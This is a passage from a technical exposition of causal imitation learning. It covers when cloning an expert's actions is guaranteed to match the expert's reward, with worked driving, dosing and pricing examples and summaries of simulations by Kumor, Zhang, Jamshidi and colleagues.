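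Suppose each exit now has a gate with its own code, 0 or 1, chosen independently by a fair coin flip. A screen in each lane shows the code for that lane's exit. As before, the driver knows from the radio which exit will be open and chooses that lane, and the barriers Z later show which exit is open. W is now the code on the screen in the driver's lane, and X2 is the code the driver enters. The reward is 1 if X2 is the code for the open exit.

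In the notation of Kumor and colleagues, the codes form an array U2 with two entries, and

W = U2[X1]

X2 = W

Y = 1 if X2 = U2[Z], and 0 otherwise.

The driver's X1 always equals Z, so the driver reads the right code and earns 1. The imitator has to pick a lane before the barriers come into view.

| Open exit | Imitator's lane | Code it reads | Code it needs | Best chance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
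| 0 | 0 | code 0 | code 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | code 1 | code 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | code 0 | code 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | code 1 | code 1 | 1 |

Whichever lane it picks, the imitator is right half the time, so its best average is 0.75, which a clone achieves by always entering the code on its screen. When the barriers appear, the imitator knows whether it is in the wrong lane, but if it is, it has already read the wrong screen and has no information about the other code.

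The only change to the diagram is a two-headed arrow between W and Y, because the codes affect both the screen and the reward. FindOx again admits X2, but it excludes W because W now shares a component with the reward, which the imitator cannot see before it acts. X1 then has a child outside O^X and must pass the check itself. It fails because its component contains Z and the imitator has not yet seen the barriers. The original numbered-bits model fails at the same two places.

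If the imitator can see the barriers before choosing a lane, X1 passes its check. The imitator can then pick the correct lane and read the correct code, as the driver does.

The validity check on W distinguishes this case from the original motorway problem without reference to any particular reward function.

### Imitators with limited memory

The completeness proof assumes that the imitator may use everything recorded before each action, including its own earlier actions. Many policies can use only part of that record. For example, a robot's controller may receive only the latest sensor readings, and a treatment rule may have to use only the last few visits.

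Bareinboim and colleagues show that the sequential criterion is sufficient for any policy space. If some covariates that the policy may use satisfy the criterion, cloning from them matches the expert. They state the converse only for policy spaces in which every action can use all the variables that precede it. For a single decision, Zhang and colleagues' theorem holds in both directions, whatever covariates the policy may use.

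When there is only one decision, a covariate that the policy cannot use can be treated as hidden, so latent projection can remove it. In a sequence, the same variable may be available for one action but not for another, so it cannot be treated as simply hidden or simply observed.

The converse can fail. Suppose a sign Z shows which of two exits is open. The expert picks a lane X1 at random, remembers the sign and takes the open exit, so X2 = Z. The lane has no effect on anything else. The imitator sees the sign when it picks a lane, but at the exit it sees only which lane it is in.

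The test fails in this policy space because X1 cannot block the path X2 ← Z → Y. Cloning also fails. The lane is unrelated to the exit in the records, so the clone picks an exit at random and earns 0.5.

But the imitator can use the lane as a memory. It moves into lane 0 if the sign shows 0 and into lane 1 if it shows 1, and at the exit it follows its lane. This strategy earns 1, and it also works in every other model with this diagram in which X1 can take at least as many values as Z. The imitator stores the value of Z in its first action, recovers it later, and chooses X2 with the recorded probabilities P(x2|z). The lane must not otherwise affect the reward, since using it as a memory changes how often the imitator chooses each lane.

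For an imitator with limited memory, passing the test therefore still guarantees that imitation can succeed, but failing it does not rule imitation out. No published graphical test seems to be complete for this case. Bareinboim and colleagues describe the fast search as a polynomial-time method only for imitators with access to everything that came before, so it doesn't apply here either. A developer can still search backwards through the combinations of permitted covariates, but this is practical only for small problems. The windowed policies for long tasks have limited memory, so a negative result for a particular window may only mean that cloning within that window fails.

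### The 2021 simulations

Kumor and colleagues simulated random models on four diagrams with two actions each, including the self-correcting case from the previous section. They chose the clone's covariates in four ways: by the sequential criterion, by the single-action test applied to each action separately, by using whichever of the expert's inputs the imitator could observe, and by using everything available at the time of the action, which they describe as the most common approach in the literature. The table gives the average absolute difference between the expert's and the clone's rewards over 10,000 random models per diagram.

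| Diagram | Sequential criterion | Single-action test | Expert's observed inputs | Everything available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.04% | wrongly reports failure | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| 4 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Sampling error alone produces gaps of about 0.04 or 0.05 per cent. The sequential criterion stays at this level in every diagram where it returns covariates, but neither of the simpler cloning rules does. In the first diagram, one of the available variables biases the clone. In the second, the clone needs a variable that the expert did not use directly. In the third, the second action has to make up for an error in the first, and both rules choose the wrong inputs for it. Using every available variable works in the second diagram, so testing only that diagram might have made this rule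 look safe in general.

But the gaps are tiny. If the reward is 1 for a successful trip and 0 otherwise, a gap of 0.27 per cent is a difference of 27 successful trips in 10,000. With success rates near 50 per cent, expert and clone would each need about 270,000 trips before a gap of this size exceeded twice its standard error. On tasks like the typical random model, a developer would hardly notice the wrong covariates even if they could observe the reward.

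The averages are a much poorer guide to the worst cases. Kumor and colleagues also report a spread for each average, probably the standard deviation across models, and this spread exceeds the average wherever a method goes wrong. For the expert's observed inputs in the third diagram, for example, the spread is 0.40 per cent. Since the gap can't be negative, many models must have gaps well below the average, while a few have much larger ones. On the motorway, where the second action also has to correct the first, cloning the exit from the lane loses half the reward, nearly 200 times the average gap in the third diagram. The averages also include models in which the clone does better than the expert, because Kumor and colleagues measured the absolute difference.

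Whether a diagram guarantees that imitation can succeed also does not predict the size of the gap. In the fourth diagram, where no policy is guaranteed to succeed, the clones were off by 0.19 per cent on average, less than the error from using the wrong covariates in the third, where perfect imitation was possible.

The monograph by Bareinboim and colleagues gives the same figures for these four diagrams, without the single-action test, so it does not add independent evidence.

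For the simulation with neural networks, Kumor and colleagues altered the highway data to fit a model in which the choice of covariates matters a great deal. By the single-action test, imitation was impossible in this model, so there was no policy to try. Only the sequential criterion produced a clone that came close to the expert's reward, so its advantage extends from discrete variables to continuous inputs and trained networks. The result doesn't show how often real drivers create such problems, because Kumor and colleagues took realistic values from the traffic data but designed the harmful causal structure themselves.

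## Using the observed probabilities when the diagram alone says no

A failed backdoor test means that in at least one model that fits the diagram, no available policy can match the expert's results. But many models that fit the diagram could not have produced the developer's records. If the records rule out every model in which imitation fails, it is still safe to imitate. Zhang and colleagues developed this idea for a single decision. Their method uses recorded consequences of the action to calculate what different policies would produce, then looks for a policy whose results match the expert's.

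### Matching a reward without knowing it

A developer may be able to identify a policy's effect without being able to imitate an expert, and vice versa. Identifying the effect means determining P(y|do(π)) from the diagram and the records, whereas imitation only requires a policy that is certain to reproduce the expert's reward, whatever that reward is.

No policy's effect on an unrecorded reward is identifiable. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two models in which the action doesn't affect the reward. The reward is 0 with probability 0.1 in one model and 0.9 in the other. Both models produce the same records, so the records can't determine a policy's expected reward. Yet every policy matches the expert in both models, because all actions have the same expected reward within each model.

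Two diagrams are enough to show all four combinations. In the first, the action X affects a recorded variable W, which affects the reward Y, and there is no confounding. The second adds an unobserved confounder of X and Y.

| Diagram | Do the records contain Y? | Are policy effects on Y identifiable? | Is imitation guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → W → Y | yes | yes | yes |
| X → W → Y | no | no | yes |
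| X → W → Y and X ↔ Y | yes | yes | no |
| X → W → Y and X ↔ Y | no | no | no |

In the third row, the diagram doesn't guarantee that any policy will match the expert, but calculating what each policy would achieve may reveal one that does.

### Practical imitability

Zhang and colleagues call the expert's reward distribution P(y) practically imitable with respect to a diagram G, a policy space Π and an observational distribution P(o) if there is a policy π in Π, uniquely computable from P(o), such that

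P(y | do(π); M) = P(y; M) for every model M that is compatible with G and produces P(o).

Ordinary imitability requires a method that works for any possible records, while practical imitability only requires a policy that works for the records at hand. Every imitable reward is therefore also practically imitable. In their June 2020 report, Zhang and colleagues called practical imitability "data-dependent imitability", which describes it better.

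With the tail-light diagram, the weaker requirement helps only if the driver always takes the same action in the same recorded situation Z. Copying that action then reproduces everything that happened, including the reward, whatever the driver was looking at. If the driver's action sometimes varies for the same Z, the records fit a model in which the tail light determines the right action, the driver always takes it, and any other action earns nothing. In that model, an imitator that cannot see the light will sometimes choose wrongly. To do better, the developer needs records of something that happened after the action.

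### Three drivers and a blind imitator

Suppose a driver watches the car in front and decides whether to brake (X = 1). The driver's car then slows down (W = 1) or keeps its speed (W = 0). The gap between the two cars is right (Y = 1) if they both slow down or both keep their speed. The records contain X, W and Y, but not what the car in front did, and the imitator cannot see that car either.

This fits a model by Zhang and colleagues:

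X = UX ⊕ UY

W = X ⊕ UW

Y = W ⊕ UY

The three hidden bits are independent. UY is 1 if the car in front keeps its speed, UX is 1 if the driver reads that car correctly, and UW is 1 if the driver's own car responds wrongly to the pedal, perhaps because of ice. Let P(UY = 1) = P(UX = 1) = 0.9 and P(UW = 1) = 0.1.

If we substitute the first two equations into the third, UY cancels and Y = UX ⊕ UW. The driver therefore gets the gap right when the reading and the car's response are both correct or both wrong, since two errors cancel. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

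The backdoor test fails because of the confounder UY. In the recorded data, the gap is right in 89 per cent of the cases where the driver doesn't brake and 50 per cent of the cases where the driver does. Both rates overestimate what the actions achieve by themselves, because the driver tends to choose the action that suits what the car in front is doing.

Pearl's front-door criterion removes the bias by splitting the effect of X on Y into two parts. It applies because X affects Y only through W and nothing unrecorded confounds X and W. The criterion gives

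P(y|do(x)) = Σ_w P(w|x) · Σ_x′ P(y|w,x′) · P(x′).

The inner sum is the effect of W on Y. It compares cases with the same recorded action x′, which removes the influence of the driver's reasons for braking, and then averages over how often each action occurs. For W = 0, the gap is right in 98.8 per cent of cases with X = 0 and in 50 per cent of cases with X = 1. The driver chooses these actions 82 and 18 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.9. For W = 1, the same calculation gives 0.1. Since W equals X nine times out of ten, we get

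P(Y = 1|do(X = 0)) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(Y = 1|do(X = 1)) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Never braking therefore gets the gap right exactly as often as the driver does. The calculation uses only recorded quantities, so the result holds in every model that fits both the diagram and the records. The car's response must be somewhat imperfect, because if W always equalled X, the records would contain no cases with X = 0 and W = 1, and we could not evaluate the formula.

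When neither action alone matches the expert, a random mixture of the two may. The policy that chooses X = 0 with probability π(0) matches the expert if

0.82 · π(0) + 0.18 · (1 − π(0)) = P(Y = 1), or π(0) = (P(Y = 1) − 0.18) / 0.64.

Suppose the driver reads the car in front correctly only 70 per cent of the time. The driver's success rate falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, but the effects of the two actions stay the same. The solution is π(0) = 0.75, so the imitator should brake at random one time in four. If the driver is never mistaken, the success rate is 0.9 and the formula gives π(0) = 1.125, which is not a probability, so no policy matches this driver.

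| How often the driver reads the other car correctly | Expert | Clone | Never braking | Policy that matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.82 | brake one time in four |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 | never brake |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 | none |

The clone, which brakes as often as the driver did, performs worse than the driver in every row. In the first two rows, the observed probabilities can be used to find a policy that does as well as the driver. In the last row, no policy can do so without the driver's information about the other car. Never braking is right whenever the car in front keeps its speed and the pedal works, so an imitator without that information can match drivers who read the other car correctly up to nine times out of ten, but not better ones. The method is therefore least likely to help with the most skilful experts, whom a developer would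 most like to imitate.

(Readers who check these numbers against Zhang and colleagues will find two slips. A footnote obtains 0.75 by changing P(UW = 1) to 0.7 instead of P(UX = 1). With that change, the expert and the policy of never braking both succeed 34 per cent of the time, while the 0.75 policy succeeds 42 per cent of the time. The closed formula in the main text also assigns the two probabilities to the wrong actions, although the appendix has them the right way round.)

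### Surrogates for an unrecorded reward

If the records contained the reward, the developer would have little reason to imitate anyone, because they could calculate the effect of each policy and choose the best one. In the first row of the table, the best policy is never to brake. Imitation is useful when the developer has recorded some consequences of the action but doesn't know how to score them.

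Call the gap S from now on, and let Y be an unrecorded reward that depends on the gap in an unknown way. The diagram is

X → W → S → Y, together with X ↔ S.

The gap is a surrogate for the reward because the action affects the reward only through the gap. The term is used similarly in medicine, where blood pressure can be a surrogate endpoint for stroke.

To define surrogates in general, Zhang and colleagues add arrows to the diagram from the imitator's covariates to X, along with a new variable X̂ that has an arrow to X. One can think of X̂ as a switch that sets whether the expert or the imitator chooses the action. A set S of recorded variables is a surrogate if it d-separates X̂ from Y in this enlarged diagram, which means that once S is known, the reward gives no further information about who chose the action.

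For a surrogate, the reward distributions under the imitator and the expert are

P(y|do(π)) = Σ_s P(y|s) · P(s|do(π))

P(y) = Σ_s P(y|s) · P(s).

The scoring rule P(y|s), which the developer cannot estimate, is the same in both lines, so a policy with P(s|do(π)) = P(s) matches the expert's reward whatever the rule is. In the proof of the backdoor test, too, the factor that cannot be estimated appears on both sides.

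This also explains why the imitator should sometimes brake for no reason. An imitator that never brakes would produce the right gap more often than the driver who is right 70 per cent of the time. Most scoring rules would presumably reward this, but the developer has assumed nothing about the rule. Braking one time in four reproduces the driver's distribution of gaps, so it is safe under any rule.

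The car's own speed W is not a surrogate, although it lies on the only causal route from the action to the reward. The path X̂ → X ↔ S → Y has a collider at X, and conditioning on W, an effect of X, opens the path. The clone matches the speeds perfectly but loses the connection between the driver's speed and what the car in front is doing, and the gap depends on that connection.

Adding variables to a surrogate can make the matching problem unsolvable. {W, S} is also a surrogate here, but using it requires a policy that reproduces the joint distribution of speed and gap. For the driver who is right 70 per cent of the time, no policy can do this, because matching the speeds requires braking 34 per cent of the time and matching the gaps requires braking 25 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that matching a set of variables requires matching all its subsets, so it is enough to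 consider minimal surrogates, which stop being surrogates if any variable is removed.

The gap is a surrogate only if certain arrows are absent from the diagram, and their absence can't be confirmed from the footage because it doesn't record the reward. If passengers also dislike hard braking, for example, an arrow runs from X to Y, and matching the gaps no longer guarantees the same reward. The developer therefore has to know what the reward depends on, even if they can't write down a reward function.

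### Giving up covariates to make effects identifiable

The developer must also be able to calculate P(s|do(π)), and some covariates prevent this. Suppose the imitator can see a car on the left, whose braking Z responds to the car in front and to ice. The ice also affects how the imitator's own car responds to the pedal, which creates the path X ↔ Z ↔ W. The collider at Z blocks this path if the policy ignores Z, so the front-door formula still works. But if the policy uses Z, the developer needs the effect of braking for each value of Z, which the records do not determine.

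The solution is to consider only policies that ignore the covariate Z, because their effects on S can be calculated. Zhang and colleagues call a set of policies an identifiable subspace if the effect of each policy in it on S is identifiable. The drawback is that a policy that uses Z might have matched the expert even if none of the remaining policies can.

Zhang and colleagues call a surrogate paired with an identifiable subspace an imitation instrument. The developer can use the recorded surrogate in place of the unrecorded reward and look for a policy in the subspace that solves P(s|do(π)) = P(s). If one exists, the expert's reward is practically imitable.

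An imitation instrument is easy to confuse with an instrumental variable, which is a source of variation in one variable that is unrelated to the hidden confounders. An imitation instrument does not have to contain any such variable. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, use instrumental variables in the ordinary sense. They first test whether a candidate is valid and then use it to learn a policy, offline or with a simulator.

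### The IMITATE algorithm

IMITATE, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, searches for an imitation instrument and a policy that solves the matching problem. Its inputs are the diagram, the policy space and the observational distribution.

1. List the policy subspaces whose effects on Y would be identifiable if the records contained Y.
2. For each subspace, list the minimal surrogates.
3. For each surrogate S, check whether the subspace's effects on S are identifiable from the actual records.
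4. If they are, look for a policy in the subspace with P(s|do(π)) = P(s). Return it if it exists, and otherwise try the next pair. Report failure when no pairs remain.

The first step discards subspaces early, even though the records do not contain Y. If a subspace belongs to an imitation instrument, its effects on S are identifiable. Recording Y as well would reveal P(y|s), so its effects on Y would then be identifiable too. A subspace that fails the first step therefore cannot be part of any instrument.

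The example with the car on the left has two subspaces, one with Z as a covariate and one without. The first step discards the one with Z. The second finds that {S} is the only minimal surrogate, the third confirms that the front-door formula applies, and the fourth solves the equation for π(0) given above.

IMITATE builds covariate sets one variable at a time, because trying every subspace would be slow with many covariates. If the effects of policies with a given set of covariates are not identifiable, adding covariates cannot help, so the search skips every larger set that contains it. This keeps the time between listed subspaces short, but the number of subspaces can still grow exponentially with the number of covariates.

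The backdoor test for a single decision fits the same scheme. If Z is an admissible set, then X and Z together form a surrogate, and matching their joint distribution means cloning the action from Z. Cloning always solves the equation in this case, so there is no need to look at the probabilities first.

Zhang and colleagues prove that IMITATE is sound, meaning that any policy it returns matches the expert in every model that fits the diagram and the records. But IMITATE can report failure even when imitation is possible. If the driver in the tail-light example always takes the same action for the same Z, copying that action is certain to succeed, yet IMITATE reports failure because the diagram contains no surrogate.

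Later work has mostly extended other parts of the theory. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* adapts surrogates to independences that hold only in some contexts. Tagor and colleagues build on the sequential π-backdoor criterion for tasks with many time steps, whereas IMITATE handles only one action.

### How often a matching policy exists

Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 random single-action models with the diagram X → W → S → Y and X ↔ S, where X, W and S were binary. The backdoor test fails for this diagram, but about half of the models were practically imitable. In those models, the reward distribution under the policy from the matching equation differed from the expert's by an average of 0.0016, compared with 0.0147 for the clone. The 0.0016 difference is sampling error.

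The figure of one half probably doesn't carry over to real tasks. As noted earlier, random models represent skilled experts poorly, and unskilled ones are easier to match. Binary variables also make matching easier. With two actions and a binary surrogate, there is one equation and one unknown, so a solution exists whenever the expert's result lies between the results of the two actions. If the footage recorded gaps in ten categories, there would be nine independent equations and still only one unknown. An exact solution would then be a coincidence, unless the imitator had more actions or useful covariates. Zhang and colleagues caution that models with more dimensions would probably show a different average bias.

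A policy that is close to a solution is still useful, though. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and S is a surrogate, the imitator's average reward differs from the expert's by at most half the total difference between the two distributions of S. Suppose the expert's gaps are right 90 per cent of the time and the imitator's 82 per cent. The total difference over the two possible gaps is 0.16, so the average rewards differ by at most 0.08 under any such scoring rule. The developer can calculate this limit before anyone uses the policy, but no comparable limit is available for the tail-light diagram.

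### Replacing the formula with a learned model

The front-door formula sums over all values of W, which is easy when W is a single bit but infeasible when W is a camera image. Zhang and colleagues avoid the sum by training a generative model of the whole recorded process and then testing policies in that model.

Each recorded variable has its own neural network, which takes as input the variable's direct causes in the diagram and some random noise. Variables that share an unobserved confounder also share noise. Other networks, called discriminators, are trained to distinguish the generated data from the records, and training continues until the two are hard to tell apart. The developer then replaces the network that generates the expert's action with a trainable policy. A new discriminator compares the resulting values of S with the recorded ones, and the policy is trained to make them indistinguishable.

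The hidden noise in the learned model may have nothing to do with the real confounder. This is harmless if the policy's effect on S is identifiable, because all models with the same diagram and observational distribution then agree about that effect, so finding any one of them is enough. Identifiability has to be checked first, because the learned model produces a prediction either way. If the policy used the car on the left, its effect would not be identifiable, and the prediction could be wrong even if the model reproduced the records perfectly.

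In 100 random models with binary variables and a matching policy, the learned policy's average reward differed from the expert's by 0.003 on average. In another 100 models without a matching policy, the difference was 0.021. The learned probability of choosing an action was less accurate, with an average error of 0.08 even in the models with a matching policy. Zhang and colleagues explain that large errors occur when both actions have nearly the same effect, so the choice hardly matters.

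They then replaced W with 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST, a standard collection for testing image recognition. A hidden bit U is 1 nine times out of ten, and the expert's action equals U nine times out of ten. The image usually shows the digit matching the action. The surrogate S usually equals the exclusive-or of U and that digit, and the reward is 1 when S is 0. The expert's average reward is about 0.76, and a clone's is about two thirds. Always choosing X = 1 gives exactly the same average reward as the expert.

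The reward distribution of the policy trained in the learned model differed from the expert's by 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for the clone. Their average rewards fell short of the expert's by about 0.03 and 0.10, respectively. The learned policy removed two thirds of the clone's error but did not reach the exact solution. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment 16 times and discarded three runs in which the image generator had collapsed, a common failure in this kind of training.

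The experiment shows that the method can work with images. In this task, however, no policy without access to U could have earned as much as an expert whose action equalled U more than nine times out of ten.

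## When more or less is known than the diagram

An arrow in a causal diagram allows one variable to influence another in all circumstances. A developer may know that the influence exists only in some circumstances, or may know something about the form of the functions relating the variables. Either kind of knowledge can make imitation possible even when the backdoor test fails. Conversely, a developer may not know whether the diagram is right.

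### Influences that stop in some contexts

*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash) describes a driver who chooses a speed X based on the speed limit S, the traffic T and other conditions. All of these are recorded except the limit, which also affects the reward Y, so the path X ← S → Y is open and the test fails. In heavy traffic (T = 1), however, the limit doesn't influence the driver's speed. This independence is context-specific, meaning it holds only for particular values of other variables.

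A labelled diagram includes such facts. A label on the arrow from A to B gives values of B's other direct causes at which A does not influence B. In the driving example, the arrow from S to X has the label T = 1. The variables in labels are called context variables, and a context is a combination of their values.

Each context has its own ordinary diagram, made by deleting the arrows that the labels rule out in that context and then all arrows into or out of the context variables, since these are now constants. The test passes in heavy traffic, where the arrow from S to X disappears, but fails in light traffic, where the arrow remains.

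Jamshidi and colleagues prove that an expert is imitable only if the test passes in every context. If the test fails in one context, we can take a model in which imitation fails in that context and make the context so common that success in the others cannot make up for it. So the driver is still not imitable overall, though a developer could use the clone only in heavy traffic.

Labels are more useful when they break the same path at different places in different contexts. Suppose a doctor chooses a drug dose X, and the reward Y is whether the drug reaches the right concentration in the blood. The records lack the patient's kidney function K. In one ward, the doctor adjusts the dose to the kidney results, but the drug leaves the body through the liver, so K doesn't affect the concentration. In the other ward, the drug leaves through the kidneys, but the results arrive after the doctor has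 chosen the dose. An ordinary diagram covering both wards must contain both K → X and K → Y, so the test fails. With labels, one of the two arrows is missing in each ward, so the test passes in both.

The imitating policy combines the rules for the separate contexts. It looks up the ward and chooses each dose as often as doctors there did. In general, each context may have its own admissible set, and the policy clones the action using the set for the current context. The imitator therefore has to observe the context.

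Passing in every context is sufficient if all direct causes of context variables are context variables too. This assumption is needed because deleting a context variable's arrows treats its value as if it were set from outside, whereas the imitator only observes it. The difference matters in the version of the icy highway where the car on the left also affects the reward. That car's braking, Z, responds to the hidden tail light and the hidden ice, and no policy is certain to match the driver. Adding a recorded factor that may affect the reward only when Z = 0 makes Z a context variable. Once we delete its arrows, nothing connects the tail light with the ice, and the test passes for both values of Z. But imitation can still fail, because the new factor may have no influence at all, so the earlier counterexample still fits the labelled diagram.

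### Why checking contexts can take long

An ordinary diagram needs one d-separation check for a single decision. Three binary context variables give eight contexts to check, and 30 give more than a billion. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in all cases would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

Their proof translates a logical puzzle called 3-SAT into a labelled diagram. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. In the diagram, each assignment is a context. A hidden bit S0 determines the expert's action and is also the start of a chain

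S0 → S1 → … → Sm → Y,

with one link for each of the m clauses before the final arrow to the reward. A label removes a link in every context that violates its clause, so the hidden bit can influence the reward only in contexts that satisfy the whole list.

If no such context exists, the imitator can ignore everything it observes and choose each action as often as the expert did. If one exists, there is a compatible model in which the expert earns at least 0.8 and no policy earns more than 0.7. A method for deciding imitability would therefore solve the puzzle. The context variables in this construction have no causes, so the problem stays hard even under the assumption that makes the condition sufficient. The result hardly matters, though, for a developer with only a few contexts.

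Jamshidi and colleagues generated random diagrams, some with hundreds of variables, and hid each variable with a probability of one sixth. Labels that involved just three context variables considerably increased the share of imitable diagrams. However, they chose the labels at random, with a probability of one half, and real developers probably know far fewer exceptions. Algorithms can learn some, but not all, context-specific independences from records.

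### Surrogates that work in one context

Labels also extend the method of matching a surrogate, such as the gap between two cars, instead of the unrecorded reward. In an example from Jamshidi and colleagues, a company sets a price X partly in response to unrecorded demand U, and sales S are a surrogate for profit. But demand also affects sales, so the developer cannot calculate how another pricing policy would change them.

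Suppose that the company ignores demand during a recession (C = 0). The recession records then show the effect of the price without confounding, which gives

P(s|do(π)) = Σ_{x,c} P(s|x, C = 0) · π(x|c) · P(c).

This formula applies the recession figures to boom years as well, so it assumes that the state of the economy affects sales only through the price. That assumption is hard to believe for a real recession. It would be more plausible if the context were the pricing manager's holiday, when a deputy sets prices without looking at demand.

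More generally, imitation is possible if every context has either an admissible set or a surrogate for which the developer can calculate the effects of policies and solve the matching equation. Jamshidi and colleagues simulated a case that needs both. In 5 per cent of cases, the price doesn't affect profit, so any rule works. In the other 95 per cent, sales are good when the price X equals the demand U. Demand is 1 four times out of five. The company responds to demand 40 per cent of the time, and when it does, it always sets X equal to U. Otherwise it sets X = 1 seven times out of ten, whatever the demand.

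The cases in which the company ignores demand show that X = 1 leads to good sales 80 per cent of the time and X = 0 only 20 per cent. The company itself achieves good sales in 77.2 per cent of cases. A policy that picks X = 1 with probability q matches this if

0.2 + 0.6q = 0.772, or q ≈ 0.95.

A clone picks X = 1 only 74 per cent of the time and achieves good sales in 64.4 per cent of cases.

| Policy | Average profit |
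|---|---|
| Expert | 1.367 |
| Algorithm of Jamshidi and colleagues | 1.358 |
| Clone that ignores the context | 1.194 |
| Clone that uses the context | 1.193 |

The algorithm falls slightly short of the expert because it had to estimate the probabilities from a finite sample. Always picking X = 1 would earn about 1.40, but a developer who doesn't know that good sales raise profit has no reason to prefer it.

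### Noise that the expert cannot see

Other methods make assumptions about the functions. They are useful if the recorded actions contain noise that the expert does not perceive. In an example from *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, airline staff choose a profit margin, but the recorded ticket price also includes fluctuating operating costs that the staff do not know about.

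A small calculation shows how such noise misleads a clone. Suppose that a driver steers back by half of the car's displacement s from the centre of the lane. A gust of wind u has already pushed the car sideways and is now turning the wheel in the same direction. Let z be the car's displacement before the gust, and let a be the recorded steering:

s = z + u

a = −0.5s + u.

If z and u are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the best linear prediction of a from s has a slope of (−0.5 × 2 + 1)/2 = 0, so the clone never steers. In the records, the wind's effect on the wheel cancels the driver's correction, and more records would not change this.

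The earlier displacement z can serve as an instrumental variable because it affects s but is unrelated to the gust. Among cases with the same z, the gusts average out, so the average displacement is z and the average steering is −0.5z. Dividing the average steering by the average displacement gives −0.5, which is the driver's rule.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, who wrote the paper with the airline example, extend this idea to long sequences. They assume that the noise is added to the intended action and that noise values k steps apart are independent. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as the instrument. If h_t is the history up to time t, the policy π has to satisfy

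E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

In other words, the policy's errors must average zero among cases with the same older history. The developer has to know k or an upper bound on it. A large k is safer, but older history is less informative about the present situation, which makes the policy harder to estimate.

Underestimating how long the noise lasts can hurt performance. When Zeng and colleagues let a confounder affect three consecutive actions instead of two, methods designed for two performed substantially worse. They therefore propose a test for candidate instruments. It uses the candidate to estimate the expert's rule, then subtracts the rule's predictions from the recorded actions. If the candidate is valid, the remainder is noise that is independent of it. Otherwise, the remainder usually still depends on the candidate.

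The test cannot detect an invalid instrument if all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian. The estimation makes the remainder uncorrelated with the candidate, and for jointly Gaussian variables this implies independence, so every candidate passes. With non-Gaussian noise, the two can be uncorrelated but still dependent, and the test can detect this. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, cautions that real datasets may not satisfy the strong assumptions that instrument-based methods often need.

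### Recovering the rule or matching the reward

Instruments help an imitator recover the expert's rule, whereas the backdoor test is about matching the expert's reward. An imitator can do either without the other. In the horn example, the imitator with three camera views earned the same reward as the driver but never learned the driver's rule of responding to the horn.

An example of the reverse case is a road with an obstacle in the middle. The driver knows from an unrecorded sign which side is open, and steers to −1 (left) or +1 (right), each half the time. The driver's average action is 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. A clone that copies the distribution of actions would pick a side at random and get past half the time.

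Shao and colleagues aim for this kind of average. Their target policy is the expert's mean intended action, given the history the imitator has seen. If that history reveals what the expert knew, the mean equals the intended action. Otherwise, the imitator may perform worse than the expert even with unlimited data. They therefore treat exact imitation as impossible in their setting and instead prove an upper bound on the lost reward.

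### When an arrow is wrong

All of these methods add assumptions to a diagram or a similar model of the situation. A mistake in the diagram can reverse the conclusion about whether imitation can succeed. For example, Jamshidi and colleagues omit the arrow from the speed limit to the speed in the case where the speed-limit driver has switched on automatic cruise control, and the driver becomes imitable.

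Mistakes about unobserved confounders are harder to notice. The table shows what happens when we add two-headed arrows to a diagram in which the covariate Z affects the action X and the reward Y, and X affects Y.

| Added arrows | Admissible set |
|---|---|
| none | {Z} |
| X ↔ Z | {Z} |
| Z ↔ Y | {Z} |
| X ↔ Z and Z ↔ Y | none |
| X ↔ Y | none |

The arrow X ↔ Y alone rules out a guarantee. X ↔ Z and Z ↔ Y are each harmless alone, but together they make Z a collider on a path between X and Y, and conditioning on Z opens that path. A developer who considered possible mistakes one at a time would miss this problem.

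The records contain only X and Z, and any joint distribution of these two variables fits all five diagrams, so the choice of diagram depends entirely on what the developer knows about driving.

An unnecessary arrow in the diagram may make the test fail even when imitation would be safe, whereas a missing arrow may produce a false guarantee. Adding an arrow can open paths but never blocks one, so a set that is admissible in a diagram stays admissible if we delete arrows. A developer who is unsure whether some arrows belong can therefore draw them all and see whether the test still passes. This doesn't help if the developer is unsure of an arrow's direction, since drawing it both ways would create a loop.

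### What the records can test

A developer can check some features of a diagram against the records. If two recorded variables have no arrow between them, the diagram may imply that they are independent, perhaps given other variables, and the records can be used to test this.

On the icy highway, the driver who watched the tail light and the one who watched the car on the left produced the same records but required different clones. Suppose the left lane has roadworks half the time, they always make the left car brake, and the records include them. The driver who watches the tail light will brake in 50 per cent of cases with or without roadworks. The driver who watches the left car will brake in 67 per cent of cases with roadworks and 50 per cent without. Recording one more variable can therefore reveal what the driver was watching.

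But the records cannot show whether the ice affects the reward, since they don't include the reward. The same applies to every other arrow into the reward and every confounder of the reward and another variable. The backdoor test always depends on such arrows, so the records can never confirm all its assumptions. Even if the reward were in the records, a test of independences could not detect any of the two-headed arrows in the table above, because one-way arrows already join every pair of variables there.

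Inferring a diagram from independences also requires assuming faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise because influences cancel exactly. The exclusive-or model of the tail light violates this assumption, because the direct influence of the speeds and positions Z on the driver's action cancels their influence through the light. A search algorithm that assumed faithfulness would wrongly rule out any influence of Z on the driver.

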